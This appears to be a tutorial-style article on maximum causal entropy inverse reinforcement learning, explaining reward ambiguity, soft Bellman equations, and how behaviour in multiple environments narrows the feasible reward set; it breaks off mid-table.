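# Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and how observing several environments narrows down the reward

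## The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which is a number for each action the agent might take in each situation, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the behaviour is given and the task is to find a reward that would explain it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) relates this problem to the study of revealed preferences in economics and psychology. Inverse reinforcement learning is used in research on animal behaviour and in engineering tasks, such as helicopter aerobatics, where good performance is easier for a person to demonstrate than to define.

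An agent's behaviour rarely determines its reward, because quite different rewards can lead to exactly the same behaviour. Even an observer who knows the behaviour perfectly may be unable to tell which reward produced it. One remedy is to observe the same agent in another environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to an added constant. Their result holds for agents that fit the maximum causal entropy model, in which the agent chooses better actions more often but not always.

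### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. Suppose a houseplant is in one of two states each day, healthy or wilting, and its owner takes one of two actions, watering it or leaving it alone. The transition probability T(s′|s,a) is the chance that tomorrow's state will be s′ if today's state is s and the owner takes action a. A healthy plant is certain to stay healthy if watered, and stays healthy with probability 0.7 if not. A wilting plant recovers overnight with probability 0.8 if watered, and never recovers otherwise. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on the plant's history.

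The reward r(s,a) is a number for each pair of state and action. For example, the owner might get 1 on a day when the plant is healthy and 0 on a day when it is wilting, minus 0.2 on any day they water it. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward tomorrow counts 0.9 times as much as the same reward today, and a reward the day after tomorrow counts 0.81 times as much.

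A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value in a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there onward:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

If the owner waters every day, a healthy plant gives a reward of 0.8 a day forever, so its value is 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. A wilting plant has a value of about 6.8 under the same policy, since it will probably recover soon. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. Daily watering is optimal here. If the owner watered only when the plant wilted, a healthy plant would have a value of about 7.0.

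The environment consists of the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. The reward is not part of the environment, so the same reward can be paired with several environments.

### Turning the problem around

Now suppose a neighbour sees the owner watering the plant every day and wants to know why. The neighbour knows the environment, in this case how plants respond to water, but not the owner's reward. In general, the inverse problem is to find the reward r given the environment and the policy of the observed agent, called the demonstrator. The observer also needs an assumption about how the demonstrator's policy depends on its reward, which Skalse calls a behavioural model. The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator is optimal.

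In practice an observer has to estimate the policy from a record of states and actions. Cao and colleagues set this difficulty aside, and most of the theory has followed their approach. If the demonstrator visits every state over and over, the share of visits to state s on which it takes action a converges to π(a|s). The observer can also estimate the transition probabilities by counting, as long as the demonstrator keeps taking every action in every state. (An optimal demonstrator typically uses a single action in each state, so the neighbour would have to learn elsewhere what happens to plants that nobody waters.) The remaining question is whether someone who knows both π and T exactly can work out r. Further observation in the same environment cannot remove any ambiguity left at this stage.

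The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour is older than reinforcement learning as a field. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) sought the criterion that a policy optimises, given the optimal policy and the constraints on the system. They found methods for solving some simple cases. A year later Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by observing optimal control policies.

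In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) noted that designers often tried one performance criterion after another until the resulting controller looked good, so the real criterion was the designer's judgement. They proposed working backwards from the control law to the criterion, and applying the method to human operators to find what criterion a person steering a machine would be optimising, if they performed optimally. Their calculations were inconclusive. They also recognised that the problem has trivial solutions, because any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal under some loss function. They therefore adopted Kalman's restrictions, which included linear systems and quadratic costs.

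Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). He posed it as finding the reward an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, its sensory inputs and a model of its physical environment. His formulation already included behaviour in a variety of circumstances. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing one of them. For a long time afterwards, most research considered only a single environment.

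### Why an optimal agent's reward has no unique answer

The simplest obstacle is a reward that is the same number c for every state and action. The agent then receives c at every step whatever it does, so every policy, including the observed one, has the value c/(1 − γ) and is optimal. For example, if a neighbour sees the owner of a plant watering it, the evidence is consistent with the owner being indifferent to everything and watering on a whim.

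A second ambiguity comes from the reward's units. Multiplying every reward by a positive number α and adding a constant c changes the value of each policy from V to αV + c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies and the optimal ones stay the same. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the scaling to counting money in dollars or cents, and the constant to background income that arrives whatever the agent does. The argument about the constant depends on the process never ending. If some action could end it, adding a positive constant would give the agent a reason to continue, and adding a negative one would give it a reason to stop.

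The remaining possibilities are more troublesome. Ng and Russell worked with rewards that depend only on the state, which one can write as a vector r with one entry per state. Let T_a be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent always takes action a, T_π the matrix when it follows its policy, and I the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 in every state.

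The product (I − γT_π)⁻¹ r is the vector V^π, which contains the value of each state under the agent's policy. Multiplying it by T_π gives the expected value of the next state when the agent follows its policy, and multiplying it by T_a gives the expected value of the next state when it takes action a. The inequality therefore requires that no alternative action lead to a higher expected next-state value than the policy does. The current reward cancels because in this setting it does not depend on the action.

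These conditions are linear inequalities, and they define a region of possible rewards rather than a single reward. The zero reward always satisfies them. If two rewards satisfy them, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. The set of rewards consistent with the behaviour is called the feasible reward set. For an optimal demonstrator, it is a cone with its tip at zero.

If the reward can depend on the action as well as the state, a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does in each state and 0 for anything else explains any behaviour. Cao and colleagues describe a looser version that allows any positive reward for the chosen action in each state. That version can fail for an agent that looks ahead, since a very large reward in one state could make it worth giving up small rewards elsewhere to get there. Equal rewards avoid this problem. In the houseplant example, this reward describes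 an owner who enjoys watering and doesn't care about the plant.

Ng and Russell called this abundance of solutions degeneracy and used heuristics to choose among them. Their main heuristic selects the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which linear programming can find efficiently. This always produces an answer, but it relies on an assumption about which explanations are natural rather than on further evidence, so the true reward may be elsewhere in the feasible set. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, still describes the problem as inherently ill-posed because many rewards can explain the same behaviour.

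### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

The difficulty of inferring a reward matters little if the goal is only to build a machine that waters the plant as its owner does. Behaviour cloning copies the policy directly, without using a reward. Similarly, Skalse argues that when inverse reinforcement learning is used for imitation, the inferred reward need not match the demonstrator's real motives as long as it helps the machine imitate well.

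Knowing the reward is useful when circumstances change. Suppose the owner moves the plant to a self-watering pot, where it does as well without watering as it used to with daily watering. The owner, who likes a healthy plant and mildly dislikes the chore, stops watering and now gets a value of 10 from a healthy plant. A cloned policy keeps watering every day and gets 8 under the owner's reward. An observer who knew that reward could have predicted the change by solving the decision problem again with the new transition probabilities. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason for inferring rewards, since a reward can in principle carry over to dynamics that nobody has yet observed, while a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics in which it was learned.

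Economists know this argument as the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas objected to forecasting the effects of a new government policy from statistical relationships estimated under the old one. Those relationships reflect decisions people made in response to the old policy, and people will decide differently once it changes. Cao and colleagues cite Lucas for this reason. A record of past behaviour is not enough to forecast behaviour under new rules; one also needs to know what people want. The argument assumes that wants stay fixed while circumstances change. If the new pot also changed how the owner felt about gardening, forecasts based on the old reward would be misleading too.

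A reward that explains the old behaviour can still lead to bad results with the new pot. An owner who simply enjoys watering would also have watered the old pot every day, and would keep watering the new one every day. A machine built to serve such an owner would therefore do exactly as badly as the clone.

Ambiguities in the reward can be sorted by whether they affect behaviour in any environment. Adding a constant to a reward, or changing its units, makes no difference to an optimal agent in any environment, so an observer does not need to resolve these ambiguities. Whether the owner likes healthy plants or likes watering does matter, because the two rewards lead to the same behaviour with the old pot but different behaviour with the new one. Amin and Singh develop this distinction into a fuller classification and argue that experiments in further environments can remove the second kind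 of ambiguity. However, a constant reward, which would make the owner indifferent between all actions, remains consistent with the behaviour of a perfectly optimal agent after any number of experiments, although it gives no basis for predicting what the agent will do.

How much the harmful kind of ambiguity matters in practice depends on how the inferred reward is used. Skalse finds that the ambiguity left by the standard behavioural models is usually unproblematic as long as the environment stays the same, but too great to guarantee that an inferred reward will work in a new one.

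### A two-state example

A simpler example than the houseplant shows the same difficulty. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, "stay" and "move". Staying keeps the demonstrator in its current state, and moving takes it to the other. The demonstrator likes being in state 1.

If the demonstrator is optimal, it leaves state 0 at the first opportunity and then stays in state 1 forever. Even if the observer knows that the reward depends only on the state, this behaviour shows just that state 1 is worth at least as much as state 0. It doesn't show how large the difference is. If the reward may also depend on the action, the demonstrator might have no preference between the states and might instead be rewarded for moving when in state 0 and staying when in state 1.

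A second environment, in which "stay" switches the state and "move" leaves it unchanged, can separate these last two explanations. A demonstrator that likes state 1 will now choose "stay" in state 0 and "move" in state 1, whereas one that likes the actions themselves will choose as before. If the demonstrator is optimal, its choices still don't show how strong the preference is, because an optimal agent acts on a slight advantage as consistently as on a large one. But if it sometimes takes the worse action, and does so less often when more is at stake, the frequency of these mistakes indicates how much better state 1 is. With a constant reward, such a demonstrator would choose between the two actions at random, so this case can be identified too.

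## The maximum causal entropy model of behaviour

To learn from a demonstrator's mistakes, an observer needs an exact rule that relates how often the demonstrator makes a mistake to how much reward the demonstrator loses by it. The maximum causal entropy model provides this rule. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced the model in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), and Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), applied it to decisions, control and games. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls it the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

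In this model the odds of one action over another grow exponentially with the difference in their values, so mistakes become rarer the more value they lose. Ziebart and colleagues started from a prediction problem rather than a theory of how people make mistakes. They asked what probabilities an observer should give to a demonstrator's actions if the observer knows only some averages of the demonstrator's behaviour.

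### Entropy and causal entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a random choice is. If an agent takes action a with probability p(a), the entropy of its choice is

H(p) = −Σ_a p(a) log p(a),

where log is the natural logarithm. A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. If one action has a probability of 0.9, the entropy falls to about 0.33, and if the choice is certain it is 0. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a rule for choosing between probability distributions that all fit the known facts: take the one with the highest entropy, because any other expresses a confidence that the facts do not support. This rule is the principle of maximum entropy.

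With a sequence of decisions, it matters what the agent knows when it makes each one. The agent sees a state, acts, and only then finds out which state comes next. Causal entropy follows this order. It adds up the uncertainty of each action given only the states and actions so far:

H(A‖S) = E[ −Σ_t γ^t log π(a_t | s₀,…,s_t, a₀,…,a_{t−1}) ].

Ziebart and colleagues took causal entropy from information theory, where engineers had used it to study communication channels with feedback. Their version covers a fixed number of steps without discounting. Gleave and Toyer add the factor γ^t so that entropy is discounted at the same rate as reward.

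More familiar kinds of entropy give odd results here. Conditional entropy measures the uncertainty about the actions given the whole sequence of states, including later ones. In the two-state example, seeing the demonstrator in state 0 and then in state 1 is enough to know that it moved. The states therefore reveal every action except the last, even if the demonstrator tosses a coin at every step. The causal entropy of the coin-tosser is correctly log 2 per step. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of the entire trajectory, states and actions together, equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the environment's own transitions. Maximising it would therefore favour actions just because their results are unpredictable.

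### From feature averages to a reward

Suppose the observer describes each state and action by a list of numbers, φ(s,a), called features. For a taxi driver, these might be the miles of motorway in a stretch of road and whether the driver turns left at the end of it. The observer knows the average total of each feature over the demonstrator's behaviour and looks for a policy with the same averages. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed in 2004 that if the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of the features, any policy that matches the averages earns the same expected reward as the demonstrator, whatever the weights are.

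Many policies can match the same averages, some of them absurd. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, give the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both figures by predicting that the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that trip drives in circles until reaching the month's totals. Maximising entropy rules this out because it spreads the interstate miles and bridges over many trips.

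The problem that Ziebart and colleagues pose in 2010 is therefore to find the policy π that maximises H(A‖S), subject to

E_π[ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t,a_t) ] = E_D[ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t,a_t) ],

where E_π is an average over the behaviour of the policy and E_D an average over that of the demonstrator. The transition probabilities T are known and fixed, so only the action probabilities can vary.

The standard method for such a problem is to attach a number, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint. Let θ be the list of multipliers, one for each feature. The quantity to maximise becomes

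H(A‖S) + θ·( E_π[ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t,a_t) ] − E_D[ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t,a_t) ] ).

The demonstrator's averages do not depend on π, so for any given θ they make no difference to which policy is best. The remaining terms are

E_π[ Σ_t γ^t ( θ·φ(s_t,a_t) − log π(a_t|s_t) ) ].

This is what a reinforcement learning agent would maximise if its reward were r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a) and it received a bonus for the entropy of its choices. The multipliers θ act as reward weights on the features, even though the original problem did not mention a reward. The right weights are those for which the policy that maximises this objective matches the demonstrator's feature averages.

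This derivation gives the entropy bonus a weight of 1. The general model maximises expected reward plus λ times entropy, where λ is called the temperature. Multiplying r and λ by the same positive number leaves the policy unchanged, so fixing λ at 1 only sets the units of reward.

The last formula also replaces the full history with the current state. Ziebart and colleagues' general framework allows an action to depend on everything that has happened so far, but when the transitions and features depend only on the current state and action, the best policy depends only on the current state. The observer must then include everything relevant in the state. *A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Heim, 2019) describes ships that reach a port through a narrow channel. After the channel, ships from the east pass an island on one side, and ships from the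 west pass it on the other. If the state records only a ship's position, the best prediction at the end of the channel is an even split, even though each ship's origin determines which side it takes.

### The soft Bellman equations

The form of the policy is easiest to see with a single decision. Suppose each action has a value Q(a), and the agent chooses probabilities p(a) to maximise

Σ_a p(a)Q(a) + λH(p).

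Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivative Q(a) − λ log p(a) − λ must be the same for every action at the maximum, so p(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)/λ). Substituting these probabilities back in gives a maximum of λ log Σ_a exp(Q(a)/λ).

In a sequence of decisions, the value of an action includes what the agent can expect afterwards. Working backwards from the end, the agent faces the same single-decision problem at each step. When the process never ends, the result is three equations that hold at every step:

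Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

v(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ )

These are the soft Bellman equations. The soft value v(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onward plus λ times the expected discounted entropy. An optimal agent obeys the ordinary Bellman equations, which have max_a Q(s,a) in place of the second line. The soft version is at least this maximum and exceeds it by at most λ times the logarithm of the number of actions. The two coincide as λ falls to zero, where the agent always takes the best action, and the agent's choices become closer to uniformly random as λ grows.

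To solve the equations, one can start with any guess for v and apply the first two lines repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the process converges to a single solution. The original derivation covered a finite number of steps. *Infinite time horizon maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning* (Bloem and Bambos, 2014) extended it to discounted rewards over an infinite future.

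In the two-state example, let the reward be 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The demonstrator can reach either state from either state, so v(1) exceeds v(0) by exactly the difference in immediate reward, which is 1. Going to state 1 is therefore better than going to state 0 by 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the demonstrator does so with probability

1/(1 + e^(−0.9)) ≈ 0.71.

The soft values are about 12.4 in state 0 and 13.4 in state 1. Of the 12.4, about 6.4 is reward and 6.0 is entropy. If the reward in state 1 were 2 instead of 1, the demonstrator would take the better action 86% of the time. An observer who knows λ can reverse this calculation and work out an action's advantage from how often the demonstrator takes it.

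The reward in these equations depends only on the current state and action. A reward for reaching a particular state still fits this form if the agent receives it as the reward of that state. Rewards that depend on the full transition, r(s,a,s′), affect choices only through their average over next states, which makes them harder to identify.

### Fitting the model to behaviour

The equations give a policy for any set of weights θ. To find the weights that reproduce the demonstrator's averages, Ziebart and colleagues repeat a short cycle:

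1. Compute the reward θ·φ(s,a) from the current weights and solve the soft Bellman equations for the policy.
2. Starting from the known distribution of first states, use the policy and the transition probabilities to compute how often the agent would visit each state at each step. Multiply by the action probabilities and the features to get the model's expected feature totals.
3. Subtract these totals from the demonstrator's, and move each weight by a small multiple of the gap.
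4. Stop when the gap is negligible.

If the demonstrator uses more motorway than the model does, the weight on motorway rises and the next policy uses more of it.

Suppose an observer of the two-state demonstrator uses one feature, equal to 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. When the demonstrator starts from state 0, the discounted total of this feature averages 6.4. With a weight of zero, the model chooses at random and its average total is 4.5. If the step size is 0.2, the gap of 1.9 raises the weight to 0.38. The model now goes to state 1 with probability 0.58 and its average total is 5.3, so the next step raises the weight to 0.61. The steps get smaller as the gap closes, and the weight converges to the true value of 1.

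This procedure is also a way of finding the reward that makes the observed actions most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood estimation. With λ = 1, the log-probability of the action at time t is Q(s_t,a_t) − v(s_t), or

r(s_t,a_t) + γE[v(s_{t+1})] − v(s_t).

Gleave and Toyer add these terms along a trajectory, weighting each by γ^t. On average the soft value of each next state cancels with the same value, subtracted one step later. The sum is then

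E_D[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t,a_t) ] − v(s₀).

When the weights change, the first term changes in proportion to the demonstrator's feature totals, and v(s₀) changes in proportion to the model's. The direction that increases the likelihood fastest is therefore the difference between the two, which is the same gap that the algorithm uses. (With γ below 1, this is a discounted likelihood in which later actions count for less.)

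The cancellation requires the demonstrator's next states to follow T, but in a finite record they follow it only approximately. Suppose a demonstrator gambles ten times at even odds and wins seven. The feature totals include the seven wins, which reflect luck as well as choice, while the likelihood of the demonstrator's choices depends only on its decisions to gamble. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that feature matching and maximum likelihood agree with unlimited data, and with limited data if the environment is deterministic. With limited data from a random environment, they differ by a correction for the luck of the transitions. This correction can also give the likelihood problem several local optima, whereas the feature-matching problem remains convex, so small steps in the right direction lead to a global optimum.

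Maximum likelihood works with any form of reward, including a neural network. Gleave and Toyer note that the original argument from entropy no longer applies when the reward is not a weighted sum of features, although the method still seems to work well in practice.

Maximising entropy determines which policy the observer should predict, but several sets of weights can produce that policy, so convexity does not make the reward unique. This happens in particular when each state-action pair has its own feature, so that the weights can represent any reward r(s,a). Matching the feature totals then means copying the demonstrator's policy in the states the demonstrator visits. Some changes to the weights do not affect the policy. The gap in feature totals never moves the weights in those directions, so the result depends partly on where the algorithm started.

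With finite weights, the model gives every action a positive probability, so it can't exactly match a demonstrator that never takes some action. Ziebart and colleagues assume this problem does not arise, and point out that requiring only an approximate match avoids it.

### Why the entropy has to be causal

Two years before the causal model, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had applied the maximum entropy principle to whole trajectories. In a deterministic environment, their model makes the probability of a path proportional to e raised to its total reward. For environments with chance, they multiplied this by the probability of each transition along the path:

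P(path) ∝ exp( total reward of path ) × Π_t T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).

A gamble shows what goes wrong. A safe option pays 1. A risky option pays 3 or −3 with equal probability, so its expected payment is 0. Let λ = 1 and ignore discounting. In the causal model the two options have values of 1 and 0, and the agent takes the safe one with probability

e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.73.

In the 2008 model, the safe path has a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.7, the winning path ½e³ ≈ 10.0, and the losing path ½e^(−3) ≈ 0.02. Dividing each weight by their sum, about 12.8, gives probabilities of 21% for the safe path, 79% for the winning path and 0.2% for the losing path. The model therefore predicts that an agent that gambles on a fair coin would win more than 99% of the time, because the formula treats the outcome of the coin as something the agent can choose with a small penalty. Raising the stakes to 10 and −10 leaves the causal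 model's probability for the safe option at 73%, but reduces the 2008 model's to about 0.02%.

The formula was an approximation from the start. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues began with a model that treats all the chance outcomes as fixed in advance, applies the deterministic formula to each possible set of outcomes, and averages the results. They considered this intractable in general and simplified it by assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour. For the gamble, the unsimplified model is easy to compute and gives the safe option a probability of 55%. This is closer to the causal answer, but it describes an agent that knows how the coin will land before it chooses. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the argument behind the stochastic version as heuristic. It adds that the published algorithms only approximated the quantities needed for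 learning, which the original authors confirmed.

An observer who uses the 2008 formula can misjudge what the demonstrator wants. For these payments, the causal model predicts that a demonstrator will take the safe option 73% of the time. Under the 2008 formula, the same behaviour would suggest that the safe option is worth much more to them than 1, or the prize much less than 3. In a similar example, Gleave and Toyer compare a reliable path to a goal with a shortcut that has an even chance of ending in a state with a reward of −100. The trajectory formula can favour the shortcut if the agent discounts later rewards heavily enough, even though the reliable path always has the higher expected reward.

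When the environment is deterministic and the starting state is known, the two models assign the same probabilities, so the simpler trajectory formula has remained in use. Guided cost learning, designed for environments too large to write out as a table, uses this formula and therefore assumes deterministic transitions. Many of the main results about its successor, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, also hold only in deterministic environments.

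### Taxi routes and a simulated helicopter

The 2008 model was designed for route choice, where chance matters little. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They modelled the road network as a deterministic environment, with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between segments as actions. Twenty-two features described the road types, speeds, numbers of lanes and turns along a route. They split the data into about 13,000 trips, discarded about 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained the model on a fifth of the rest, and tested it on 7,403 trips.

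Each trip had its own destination, so it was technically a separate environment. The researchers assumed that the drivers' preferences did not depend on their destination, and fitted one set of reward weights to all the trips. This was an early case of inferring one reward from many environments, though the purpose was to predict routes rather than to narrow down the reward.

They compared four approaches. One predicted the fastest route from speed categories. Another, maximum margin planning, looked for weights that made the drivers' routes better than the alternatives by a clear margin. An action-based model made the probability of each turn depend exponentially on the value of the best route after it, and the researchers tested both its most probable route and the cheapest route according to its weights. The results for the predicted routes were:

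| Method | Distance shared with actual route | Trips with at least 90% of distance shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based model, most probable route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action-based model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy model | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum entropy model's lead over the action-based model was statistically significant, though only one to three percentage points. But on a geometric average, it gave the routes that drivers took about 2.9 times the probability that the action-based model did.

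The action-based model and the maximum entropy model treat branching roads differently. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One road out of A leads to a single route, and the other later divides into two. The action-based model gives each road out of A half the probability, so the routes have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The soft Bellman equations also give one third, because a fork with two equally good continuations adds λ log 2 to the soft value, which doubles the odds of heading towards it.

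*Navigate Like a Cabbie* used the same drivers but trained on 80% of the routes and added features for traffic, time of day and individual road segments. The predicted routes now shared 82.6% of their distance with the actual ones. The fastest-route method scored almost the same as before, 72.5%, so the improvement probably came from the extra data and features. A Markov model, which predicted turns from how often drivers had made them on the way to similar destinations, scored about 62%. It could not predict journeys well if they were rare in the data, whereas a driver's preference for certain kinds of road applies to any journey. With the destination known, the reward-based model predicted the next turn correctly at 93.2% of 55,725 intersections, compared with 86.2% for the best Markov model.

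These experiments tested predictions of behaviour on an unchanged road network. They could not show that the weights were the drivers' real preferences, since other weights might have predicted the same routes.

In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal model on a task with random transitions. They added noise to the actions of a controller that was optimal for hovering a simulated helicopter, and recorded five flights of 100 steps. Maximum margin planning did badly because no cost function makes such noisy flying optimal. The causal model was designed to match the average performance of the demonstrations, noise included. A controller that was optimal for the inferred cost function did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. A guarantee of doing at least as well is possible despite the ambiguity of the reward because the new controller flew the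 same helicopter.

### What justifies the model

The derivation offers a reason to use the model for prediction. Suppose that each time the demonstrator acts, the observer's loss is −log of the probability they gave to that action, so confident errors are heavily penalised. An adversary may choose any demonstrator with the known feature averages. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case expected loss. This guarantee assumes that the observer knows T and that the features capture what matters. It does not show that the demonstrator chooses at random or values entropy. The randomness may only reflect what the observer doesn't know. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* attributes the remaining variation in drivers' routes to influences that the model does not observe.

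Two other arguments treat the formula as a description of the demonstrator. One appeals to bounded rationality, the idea that people choose sensibly within limits on their time and attention. Suppose an agent starts from a uniformly random choice and is penalised for departing from it, with the penalty measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). Maximising reward minus λ times this penalty gives the same policy as maximising reward plus λ times entropy. On this view, λ represents how hard it is for the agent to choose carefully. Gleave and Toyer stress the practical benefit that the model can treat imperfect actions as mistakes, so no demonstration is impossible under it.

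The other argument comes from random-utility models, which economists use to explain choices between products or means of transport. In these models a person always picks the option they like best, but each option's appeal includes a part that the observer can't see. If the unseen parts are independent between actions and over time, and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale λ, the probability of each action is again proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). On this account the demonstrator makes no mistakes, and the term that looks like a reward for entropy is the benefit of being able to pick whichever action is most appealing at the time. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021), a study of drivers' routes in a large Brazilian city, derives maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a special case of such a model.

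Because of the independence assumption, the predicted probabilities depend on how the observer lists the actions. If two actions have equal values, each has a probability of one half. If the observer lists one of them as two separate but equivalent actions, the combined probability of that pair rises to two thirds. This may be reasonable when the pair are different routes, but not when they are two lanes of the same road, since a driver's hidden reasons for taking one lane would usually apply to the other.

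None of these arguments guarantees that λ stays the same when the environment changes. If λ reflects how difficult it is to choose carefully, a more hurried setting could raise it. If it measures the spread of hidden influences, it will depend on which influences are present. An observer who combines behaviour from two environments usually has to assume that λ is known in both, because a demonstrator that cares less about the outcome can behave identically to one that chooses more erratically. People also make systematic errors that no value of λ can reproduce.

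## What behaviour in one environment reveals

The soft Bellman equations lead from a reward to a policy, and the observer has to go the other way. Taking the logarithm of the policy equation gives

λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − v(s).

The observer knows the left-hand side. If a demonstrator with λ = 1 takes one action 62.2% of the time and the other 37.8%, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.5, so the first action's Q-value is 0.5 higher. But Q(s,a) is the sum of immediate reward and future value, and the policy depends only on that sum, so the observer can't tell how much of the difference comes from each.

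### Every reward that fits a policy

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much this leaves open. Take a policy π that gives every action a positive probability, as a maximum causal entropy policy always does, and choose any function v, meaning any number for each state. There is then exactly one reward for which π is the maximum causal entropy policy and v is the soft value:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) v(s′).

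There cannot be more than one such reward, because replacing Q(s,a) in the first equation by r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) and rearranging gives this formula. It remains to check that the reward really produces π and v. With this reward, and with v as a guess for the soft value, Q(s,a) equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The second soft Bellman equation then gives

λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ_a π(a|s) = v(s),

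since the probabilities add up to 1. The guess therefore solves the soft Bellman equations. They have only one solution, so v is the soft value, and the third equation returns π.

The argument holds for any v. The simplest choice is zero everywhere, which makes the reward λ log π(a|s). An agent with this reward has no reason to look ahead, because every state is worth the same. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a trivial estimator. It fits any observed behaviour perfectly, whatever the demonstrator wants.

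Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each value v(s). Extra actions don't help, since each one adds n unknown rewards and n new probabilities. One of the n missing numbers is harmless, because raising v by c in every state only adds the constant (1 − γ)c to the reward. The other n − 1 can affect what the observer predicts in a new environment.

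The feasible reward set is still much smaller than for an optimal demonstrator. It contains the zero reward only if the demonstrator chooses actions uniformly at random. If the observer knows λ, the scale of the reward is no longer arbitrary.

Cao and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a randomly generated environment of ten states and five actions, with γ = 0.95 and λ = 1. They gave a fitting procedure the exact policy and transition probabilities, so there was no sampling error, and ran it from six random starting points. The fitted reward reproduced the action probabilities with errors of around 0.0001, but it did not match the true reward. The policy supplied only 40 independent numbers to determine the reward's 50 entries, so ten remained free.

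### The two-state demonstrator

The two-state example is small enough to show the whole feasible set. From here on, γ = 0.5, λ = 1, and "stay" and "move" always succeed. This is environment A.

First, let r be the same reward as before, which is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. State 1 is again worth 1 more than state 0, so with γ = 0.5, heading for state 1 is worth 0.5 more than heading for state 0. The demonstrator therefore heads for state 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62.2%.

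Now suppose the agent has a different reward, r′, which gives it nothing for being in either state but 0.5 for moving out of state 0 and 0.5 for staying in state 1. The two states are equally valuable, because each offers one action with a reward of 0.5 and one with a reward of 0. Future rewards therefore don't affect the choice, and the immediate reward alone gives the same advantage of 0.5 and the same 62.2% probability.

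These are two points on a line. Let d be the amount by which the soft value of state 1 exceeds that of state 0. By the theorem, any d is possible, and if staying in state 0 pays nothing, the other rewards are 0.5 − 0.5d for moving out of state 0, 0.5 + 0.5d for staying in state 1, and d for moving out of state 1. Here are some examples:

| d | Stay in 0 | Move out of 0 | Stay in 1 | Move out of 1 | Advantage now | Advantage later |
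|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
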